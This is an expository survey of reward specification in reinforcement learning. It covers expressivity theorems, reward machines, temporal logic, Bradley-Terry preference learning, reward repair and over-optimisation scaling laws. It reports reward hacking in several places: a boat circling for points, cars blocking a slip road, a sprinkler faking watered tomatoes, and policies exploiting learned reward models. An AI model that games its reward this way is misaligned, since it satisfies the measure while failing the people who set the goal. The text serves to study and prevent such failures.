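Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between outcomes rather than from a list of policies. An outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, or a lottery that produces one of several histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms, completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, temporal γ-indifference.

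- *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Liking apples and bananas equally is allowed, but having no view on how justice compares with mercy is not.
- *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out preferences that go round in a circle.
- *Independence* means that mixing the same alternative into two options does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
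- *Continuity* means that if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The can-collecting robot had such a break-even point, where searching on a low battery was worth as much as doing nothing. A designer who would accept no chance of a crash, however small, in return for any number of completed trips has no break-even point.
- *Temporal γ-indifference* means that putting the same step in front of two outcomes multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on the step, but not on the two outcomes.

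The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to give every history h a utility u(h), such that the designer always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility that it brings. But that change might depend on everything that happened before, so the reward might not be Markov. Temporal γ-indifference removes the dependence. If t·h means step t followed by history h, then

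u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is a reward for the step alone and γ(t) is the discount factor for that step. Allowing the discount factor to vary from step to step gives more freedom than the usual definition of the return. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The office wants different jobs done in the two rooms, which violates temporal γ-indifference. Let d be the utility of restocking the print room minus the utility of cleaning it. After the robot has cleaned the kitchen, the office prefers that it restock the print room, so γd must be positive, where γ is the discount for cleaning the kitchen. After the robot has restocked the kitchen, the office prefers that it clean the print room, so γ′d must be negative, where γ′ is the discount for restocking the kitchen. Neither discount can be negative,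 so d would have to be both positive and negative.

Memory can repair this kind of violation, but not a violation of independence. Suppose a robot carries coffee and may spill at most half a cup per trip on average. Walking scores 5 for speed and spills half a cup, running scores 9 and spills a whole cup, and crawling scores 1 and spills nothing. Running breaks the limit, so walking is better. But if a coin toss decides between each of these and crawling, the preference reverses. Walking or crawling scores 3 on average, while running or crawling scores 5 and spills an average of half a cup, which is within the limit. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that limits on averages can violate independence, and that they can also violate continuity. Even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot represent the preferences in such cases, because no utility function over histories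 can represent them.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

The axioms are hard to apply to a practical goal, so Skalse and Abate studied three common kinds of goal directly.

For goals with several objectives, they prove that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several scores only if a weighted sum of those scores gives the same ranking. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on safety and speed, and the designer wants the worst score to be as high as possible. The designer would choose (4, 4), but no positive weights give it the highest total. With equal weights of 1, it totals 8 and the others total 10 each. With unequal weights, the policy that scores 10 on the more heavily weighted objective still beats it. Except in trivial cases, a scalar Markov reward also cannot express a strict order of priority, a count of how many targets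 the agent meets, or the aim of maximising one score while keeping another above a minimum.

Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. A cautious designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution by applying a curve, such as a square root, to the total. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, while the gamble's average square root is about 1.7, so the certain option scores higher. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can build in such a curve when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions the same way, the return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant.

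Whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much the agent has already earned. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can express this preference only if the state includes the amount already received.

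The theorem on risk has exceptions, because its proof considers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In an environment that branches like a tree, so that each state identifies the path to it, a designer can build any attitude to risk into the reward. Skalse and Abate consider this of little use, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not work in other environments.

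Skalse and Abate's third kind of goal, which they call modal, concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "always be able to return to the start". In a building with a known layout, the designer can penalise every room from which there is no way back. In another building, different doors might lock behind the robot, so the list of rooms would change. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal goal in one known environment, but that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal goal in all environments. This is a serious limit, since people often use reinforcement learning because they lack a complete description of the environment. Modal goals are also useful for safety. An agent that avoids states close to an accident is less vulnerable to errors in its training simulator than one that avoids only the accident itself.

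### What a list of scores adds

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) gets around the limits of a single reward number by using several, and counts a policy as acceptable if its return on each number reaches a set minimum. In the two-room example, suppose restocking earns (1, −1) and cleaning earns (0, 0), with minimums of 2 and −8 and a discount factor of 0.9. The robot then has to collect between 2 and 8 discounted points for restocking. RC (about 5.3) and CR (about 4.7) are therefore acceptable, while RR (10) and CC (0) are not.

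Miura proves that this always works for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, provided that no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state and action. Setting a minimum for a score excludes every point on one side of a flat boundary. Deterministic policies lie at the corners of the set of possible points, so one boundary can exclude any of them without excluding the others. This may take as many scores as there are unacceptable policies, which could be billions.

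The result does not extend to policies that act at random. A robot that tosses a coin at every stop collects 5 discounted points for restocking and passes the test, although it does the same job in both rooms on half of its round trips. Adding more scores would not exclude it, because its expected visits are the average of those of CR and RC. So a list of scores can express a goal that a single number cannot, and still accept behaviour that the designer would reject. Remembering the previous job handles this example better.

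### Reward machines and temporal logic

Many goals that depend on history, such as "fetch the coffee, then deliver it, and never spill", have a simple structure. Rewarding a robot for being at the desk does not express this goal, because the robot may have arrived without any coffee. A reward machine is a short list of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. It keeps track of the stage the task has reached.

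| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Robot picks up coffee | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot spills coffee | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the desk | Delivered | 1 |

Other events leave the stage unchanged and earn nothing. If the agent can see the current stage along with its surroundings, the reward is Markov again and standard learning algorithms work. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine supplies just enough memory for this. A designer can also reward each stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) includes an office task in which the agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing successive sub-tasks in the right order.

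A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it cannot count without limit. It can enforce "search at most twice a day", but not "bring back as many cups as you took out" if the number of cups has no upper bound. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting. Standard reward machines also always give the same reward for the same event, so they cannot represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* proposes a version that can.

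Linear temporal logic, or LTL, states the goal as a formula about the whole run. It adds symbols such as ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always" to ordinary logic. The coffee task becomes

◇(fetch ∧ ◇deliver) ∧ □¬spill

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". In words, the robot eventually fetches the coffee and then eventually delivers it, and it never spills. A run either satisfies the formula or does not, and the agent's aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

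The reward machine in the table and the formula have similar descriptions in English, but they can favour different behaviour. Suppose a robot can run to the desk, which takes 10 steps and spills the coffee 5% of the time, or walk there, which takes 20 steps and never spills. With a discount factor of 0.99, running has an expected return under the reward machine of 0.95 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.87. Walking has an expected return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, so the robot runs. Under the formula, walking succeeds with probability 1 and running with probability 0.95, so the robot walks. But the formula doesn't reward speed, so a robot that takes 20,000 steps satisfies it just as well.

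Training an agent to satisfy such a formula is harder than writing it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the usual method. A program translates the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress much as a reward machine does, and combines it with the environment. The designer must still decide when the combined system should give a reward, and how much. According to Shao, existing methods that guarantee the best policy leave it unclear how to set their most important parameters, and they need so much experience that they can be impractical, while Shao's method needs less.

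*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For any two of these five, each can express tasks that the other cannot: reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL), the long-run average reward per step, a nonlinear function of the expected return, and reward plus a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices among actions.

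The most general options in the comparison, such as a ranking of all policies, can express everything that the options below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none is practical to optimise in general. They conclude that no option is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, so a designer has to choose one that suits the task. This is manageable for many goals, since Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and some risk-sensitive and modal goals.

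### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* proposes that abilities come from maximising reward. Silver and colleagues explicitly separate this hypothesis from the claim, suggested by the title, that one number can express any goal. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it discovered new openings in the board game Go and learned to play safe when ahead.

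In support of their reply, Vamplew and colleagues point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and that the value an animal's brain places on food rises with hunger. This is weak evidence against scalar reward, because a single number can also depend on hunger, as the rewards in the Hungry Thirsty game did. Their argument about changing priorities is better. An agent that learns about each objective separately can switch to a new balance almost at once, whereas an agent that has seen only a combined total has little information about how to adjust.

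The expressivity theorems do not settle the dispute. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent risk aversion, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. But their definition lets the environment respond to the whole history, so the reward need not be Markov, and a reward that depends on history can express risk aversion. A scalar reward still cannot express strict priorities, because they violate continuity, but an agent could become highly capable without them. The hypothesis is also difficult to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and colleagues repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence.

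*Reward is enough* suggests that many different rewards could lead to similar abilities, which is its most important point for reward specification. If this is right, an agent's competence is poor evidence that its designers chose the right reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and, in pursuit of pebbles, learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation. Silver and colleagues present this as a path to general intelligence, while Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

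### From existence to design

The main objection to this line of work is that a designer can know a suitable reward exists without knowing what to write. Each method for finding a reward needs the goal as an input. The linear programming test needs a list of acceptable policies, and Bowling and colleagues' algorithm for building a reward needs the designer's preferences between lotteries over histories. *MLREF* (2026), which uses language models to design rewards, defines the task as finding the reward whose trained policy scores best on a given measure of success. Somebody has to supply that measure, and it can leave things out just as a reward can.

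Lists of acceptable policies are especially open to this objection, because a designer who could write one could install a policy from it and skip the training. Bowling and colleagues similarly worry that defining a goal as a set of behaviours leaves the agent little to work out. Vamplew and colleagues make the point with the squirrel example, arguing that saying a squirrel maximises a reward called "survival" does not help anyone construct a reward that would make a machine behave like one.

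Evidence from hand-written rewards supports the objection. More than half of the participants submitted a reward that did not express the goal of the Hungry Thirsty game, even though a simple reward could express it.

However, the objection is much weaker against the negative results. A designer who knows that no Markov reward can express a goal can stop adjusting weights and instead add memory, use several scores or choose another kind of objective. Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that in some situations even careful reward design and shaping will not reliably produce the desired behaviour.

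The negative results also apply to rewards learned from people. Subramani and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, warn that most methods for learning rewards assume a scalar Markov reward. If what people want depends on history that the state leaves out, or on strict priorities, these methods cannot recover it, however much data they have.

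## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

People who cannot write down a reward can often say which of two results they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward model to their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well under that model. The designer no longer has to choose weights for the reward, but a wrong assumption about how people choose leads to wrong inferences about the reward.

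### From choices to scores

Suppose a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and people choose A three times out of four. The reward model, usually a neural network, gives each answer a score r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Rearranging the formula gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), so a win rate of 75% implies a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. Score gaps add, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must lead C by about 2.20 and should beat C 90% of the time. Designers can check this by asking people to compare A with C.

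To fit the scores, the program looks for those that make the observed choices most likely. With three wins for A and one for B, the likelihood is P³(1 − P), which is highest when P = 3/4. With many pairs, the program minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen over rejected)

The reward model computes a score from an answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody compared. During policy training, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, partly because a policy can exploit errors in the learned scores.

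For robots and games, people usually compare two short clips of behaviour, called segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all recent work assumed people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. The partial return then replaces r in the formula.

### Different rewards that fit the same choices

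Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 3 on one prompt and a recipe scores 2 on another, the poem is not necessarily the better answer. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the policy only has to choose among answers to one prompt.

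Adding a constant to every reward does serious harm when the agent can affect how long a task lasts. If a robot's true reward is −1 per step until it reaches a desk, it should hurry. Adding 2 to every reward gives +1 per step, and the best policy is never to arrive. If people compare segments of equal length by partial return, both rewards predict the same choices. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, rewards learned this way performed extremely badly in tasks that end at a goal, unless the researchers added a workaround. Comparisons of single steps, the usual kind for language models, also give no information about the discount factor, because they include no later rewards to discount.

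Perfectly consistent answers create another ambiguity. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case. People who judge by partial return and never make mistakes will prefer winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, either way, so no number of their comparisons can distinguish the two rewards.

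People's mistakes help in estimating the size of a score gap, because under Bradley-Terry they become rarer as the gap grows. People would mistakenly choose the safe option over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. Nobody is likely to collect enough comparisons to see that difference. Asking people to compare the gamble itself with the safe option would be much quicker.

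### How consistent people are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures how often people change their minds. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

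The Bradley-Terry model allows for such changes of mind. If someone independently picks A with probability P each time, two choices agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². If P is the same for every pair in a group, the 73.9% agreement on strong preferences implies a P of about 85% and a score gap of about 1.7, while the 58.6% agreement on slight ones implies a P of about 71% and a gap of about 0.9. On these assumptions, even a perfect reward model would mispredict about 15% of the strong preferences and 29% of the slight ones.

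For their own reward model, the researchers responded by keeping only the 291 pairs with strong preferences. This removes noise but also close calls, and a Bradley-Terry model infers that two answers are nearly equal from frequent disagreement about which is better.

### When Bradley-Terry is false

People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model then finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to people's actual choice probabilities. Closeness is averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The learned reward therefore depends on which comparisons the designers collected.

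The table gives a made-up example with three answers. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so people's real preferences do not form a cycle.

| Pair | People's real choices | Fit with equal numbers of each pair | Fit with ten times as many A–B comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% | 53% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 76% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank B first, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A policy trained on this reward would learn to give B, although most people prefer A to B. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not correct the error, but collecting more comparisons of A with B alone would.

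Pukdee and colleagues also find that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if the winning and losing answers to each prompt are statistically independent. Developers can arrange this by having one program write good answers and another write bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how often the good program writes it divided by how often the bad program does. An answer that the good program gives 30% of the time and the bad program 10% of the time scores ln 3. Because the score measures how the two programs differ, it reflects what people want only if the developers chose those programs well.

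The comparisons also have to link all the options, directly or indirectly. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never across the two pairs, the difference between A's and C's scores remains unknown. Pukdee and colleagues find that these links and the size of the score gaps together determine how much data a good fit needs.

### Judging rewards or judging decisions

Partial return ignores where a segment ends. Suppose a robot earns −1 per step and starts five steps from the desk. In one segment it takes two steps towards the desk, and in another two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so if people compare segments by partial return, as is usually assumed, they will choose between these two at random.

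Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. When every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the highest return available from a state. The robot that moves closer has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that moves away ends up seven steps from the desk, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the robot that moves closer.

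Sometimes the two assumptions predict opposite preferences. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return because the scrape loses points, but the car that escapes has the lower regret. When outcomes depend on chance, regret depends on how the expected return of the chosen action compares with that of the best action, not on luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The assumptions agree when outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

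Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret determine which policies are optimal. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, the highest-ranked segments are exactly the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward that best fits the comparisons therefore has the same optimal policies as the true reward. This holds even if people make no mistakes, the discount factor is unknown or tasks vary in length. However, the proof assumes that people judge by regret. It also does not establish how the learned reward ranks suboptimal policies, which matters when training fails to find an optimal one.

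To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a van making deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants were taught these values as dollar amounts, so they knew the true reward. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons by 50 people.

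Regret predicted these participants' choices better than partial return did, but neither assumption predicted individual choices well. The average loss per comparison was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made.

The researchers also learned rewards from the choices and trained policies on them. With about 180 comparisons or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90, the regret assumption did so more often than the partial return assumption. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help partial return. Without these comparisons, it did worse than random behaviour.

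This is good evidence against partial return, but it comes from one small game. Regret assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks that need expertise. Regret is also harder to compute, because V depends on the reward that the program is still learning. The difference between the assumptions largely disappears for language models that give one answer to one prompt, but it would matter more if developers asked people to compare whole conversations or long pieces of work by an agent.

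### Small errors in a model of behaviour

Programs can also infer a reward from what people do, without asking for comparisons. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, needs a model of how people act. Researchers usually assume that people act optimally, or that they make random mistakes but make fewer when more is at stake.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far a learned reward can be from the true one when the model used to infer it is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. They prove that an algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, is not guaranteed to learn a reward less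 than 0.5 from the true one.

A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose a person can walk from home to work directly or through a park. Any reward for the two routes can be changed by adding 900 for reaching the park and subtracting 1,000 for the next move, from the park to work. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900, so the changes cancel, and an algorithm that assumes 0.9 cannot distinguish the new reward from the old one. But if the person's discount factor is 0.91, the changes make the park route 10 points worse. If it was 1 point better than the direct route before, it is now 9 points worse. The changes are potential-based shaping with a discount factor that does not match the person's.

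Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the environment works. On a slippery grid, where a move to the right may also drift up or down, two rewards can have the same expected value for every move. If the grid is not slippery, one may favor moving right and the other moving left. By contrast, misjudging how prone people are to random mistakes does no harm in the standard models.

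These theorems cover the worst case, where one pair of confusable rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. An algorithm biased towards simple rewards might never learn a reward with 900 added in one place and 1,000 subtracted in another. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may help, provided the true reward is still among them. Their results concern rewards learned from observed behaviour, so they do not show that rewards learned from comparisons are equally fragile.

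Standard models of behaviour also assume that people already know how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They assume that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which genre is best, but is not guaranteed to learn how good the others are. If the viewer still chooses other genres occasionally, and chooses the better ones more often, those imperfect choices reveal more about how strongly the viewer prefers one genre to another, as in the gamble.

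### Getting people to fit the model

Designers can also address the mismatch by changing how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used a version of the delivery game to try to change how people turn their wants into choices, without changing the wants.

The table shows whether each intervention made people's choices fit the intended assumption better than the choices of a control group.

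| Intervention | People per group | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to judge by partial return or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the true reward. Training people is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game overloaded them. The control group's choices in the new game already fitted regret fairly well, so training also had less room to improve the fit.

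Changing the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decisions did not significantly shift choices towards regret in either the ordinary game or a version with random events.

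Training people to judge by partial return made their choices fit that assumption better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return. When two rewards imply the same choices under an assumption, getting people to follow it closely does not help distinguish them. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people's average agreement with the rule they had learned was also lower for partial return (4.2) than for regret (6.3).

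The interventions were easy to evaluate because the researchers had taught the participants the true reward. Outside such an experiment, it would be hard to tell whether training had only made people's answers clearer or had also led them to leave out something they cared about.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Comparisons can also correct a reward that somebody has already written. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method preference-based reward repair. It keeps the hand-written proxy and adds a learned correction g:

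r(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The correction is a neural network that starts at zero. The program trains a policy on the current reward. It then collects runs from that policy and from a reference policy, such as an existing controller. People compare runs from the two policies, the program updates the correction, and the cycle repeats.

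In the CoastRunners boat race, for instance, a boat that circles to hit targets might score 1,200 points, while a reference boat that finishes the race might score 1,000. If people prefer the boat that finishes, the program could either add points for finishing or remove points for circling. The repair method is biased towards removing points, because most known cases of reward hacking involve giving too much reward for some behaviour.

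The method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. When the hand-written reward ranks a pair of runs as people do, the first penalty discourages corrections to either run. When the ranking is wrong, the second discourages corrections to the run people preferred, so most of the correction goes to the other run. Both penalties fade over time, which lets the method also fix rewards that are too low.

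Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill tested the method in four simulations with known reward-hacking problems:

- *Pandemic lockdowns.* The hand-written reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy keeps strict rules in place when infections are low.
- *Insulin for diabetes.* The reward puts saving money ahead of the patient's health, and the policy does the same.
- *Motorway traffic.* The reward is average speed, so self-driving cars block a slip road to stop others from joining.
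- *Watering tomatoes.* The agent visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered.

They compared repair with several alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, learning the correction with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and keeping the policy close to the reference policy. After two updates, repair beat every alternative in three of the four simulations and equalled the best in the traffic simulation. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four, and it always outperformed the reference policy. Repair was less stable and scored lower without the two extra penalties. When the reference policy was an untrained network, repair still matched or beat the alternatives.

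Each result in these tests is an average of three training runs. A program, rather than people, generated the choices from the true reward, using the Bradley-Terry model over whole runs. The tests therefore show that comparisons can efficiently repair omissions and bad weights when people choose as the model assumes. They did not measure how well repair works when people misjudge long runs or change their minds.

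Repair also does not fix failures of form, because the corrected reward is still a Markov reward. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons based on regret, the theory guarantees only that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, which may itself be bad. In the insulin simulation, the patient's results eventually got worse when training against the repaired reward continued for longer than it had during the repair.

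## Training against an imperfect reward and measuring the damage

The patient's decline in the insulin simulation illustrates Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the measure is the proxy reward, and over-optimisation means increasing it past the point where the true objective starts to fall.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

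A reward model can be right on average and still mislead a policy. Suppose the true quality of a language model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. An answer picked at random has an expected error of zero. The highest-scoring of 405 answers scores about 4.2 points above average, and half of that is error, because choosing by score favours high error as much as high quality.

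Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a score gain that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With an error variance three times the quality variance, only a quarter of the gain is real. But errors of this kind cannot make the true quality fall, because a higher score still means a higher expected quality. A decline needs some other kind of error, and Gao and colleagues use a list of four by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018):

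- *Regressional.* Selection picks up random error, as in the example above.
- *Extremal.* The policy moves to answers unlike any in the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may give a high score to a 5,000-word reply to a yes-or-no question.
- *Causal.* The reward model relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
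- *Adversarial.* The policy actively manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues expected extremal errors to cause most of the decline they measured. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial errors, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

### The proxy-gold test

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the small model's score and the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

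KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is

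KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking all the answers the model might write from 0 (lowest proxy score) to 1 (highest). Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by about n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u over the selected answers is −1/n, so the divergence, which is the average logarithm of this ratio, is ln n + (n − 1)(−1/n). With n = 405, this is 6.0 − 1.0, or about 5. Doubling it to 10 takes about 60,000 answers. The formula assumes that the model almost never writes the same answer twice, and overstates the divergence when it does.

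### The curves

In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The score starts at zero for the original policy. The constant α (alpha) describes the initial gain, and β (beta) describes how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, the gold score would peak at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, more than 40 times as many, the gold score would be only 1.16.

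The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the scores well when they tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger proxy models led to higher gold scores and a slower decline. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, and the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve and to over-optimise, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

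These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, now several generations old. The gold evaluator is itself a reward model, so the experiments do not measure any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may closely resemble one another, in which case a proxy would match the gold evaluator better than it would match human preferences.

### What later measurements found

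The same pattern appears in ordinary training. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes runs in which the training reward keeps rising while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, that these methods still over-optimise. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

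Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ (sigma), and comparisons carry information only about the answers that appear in them. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most K, cannot improve average quality by more than

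σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

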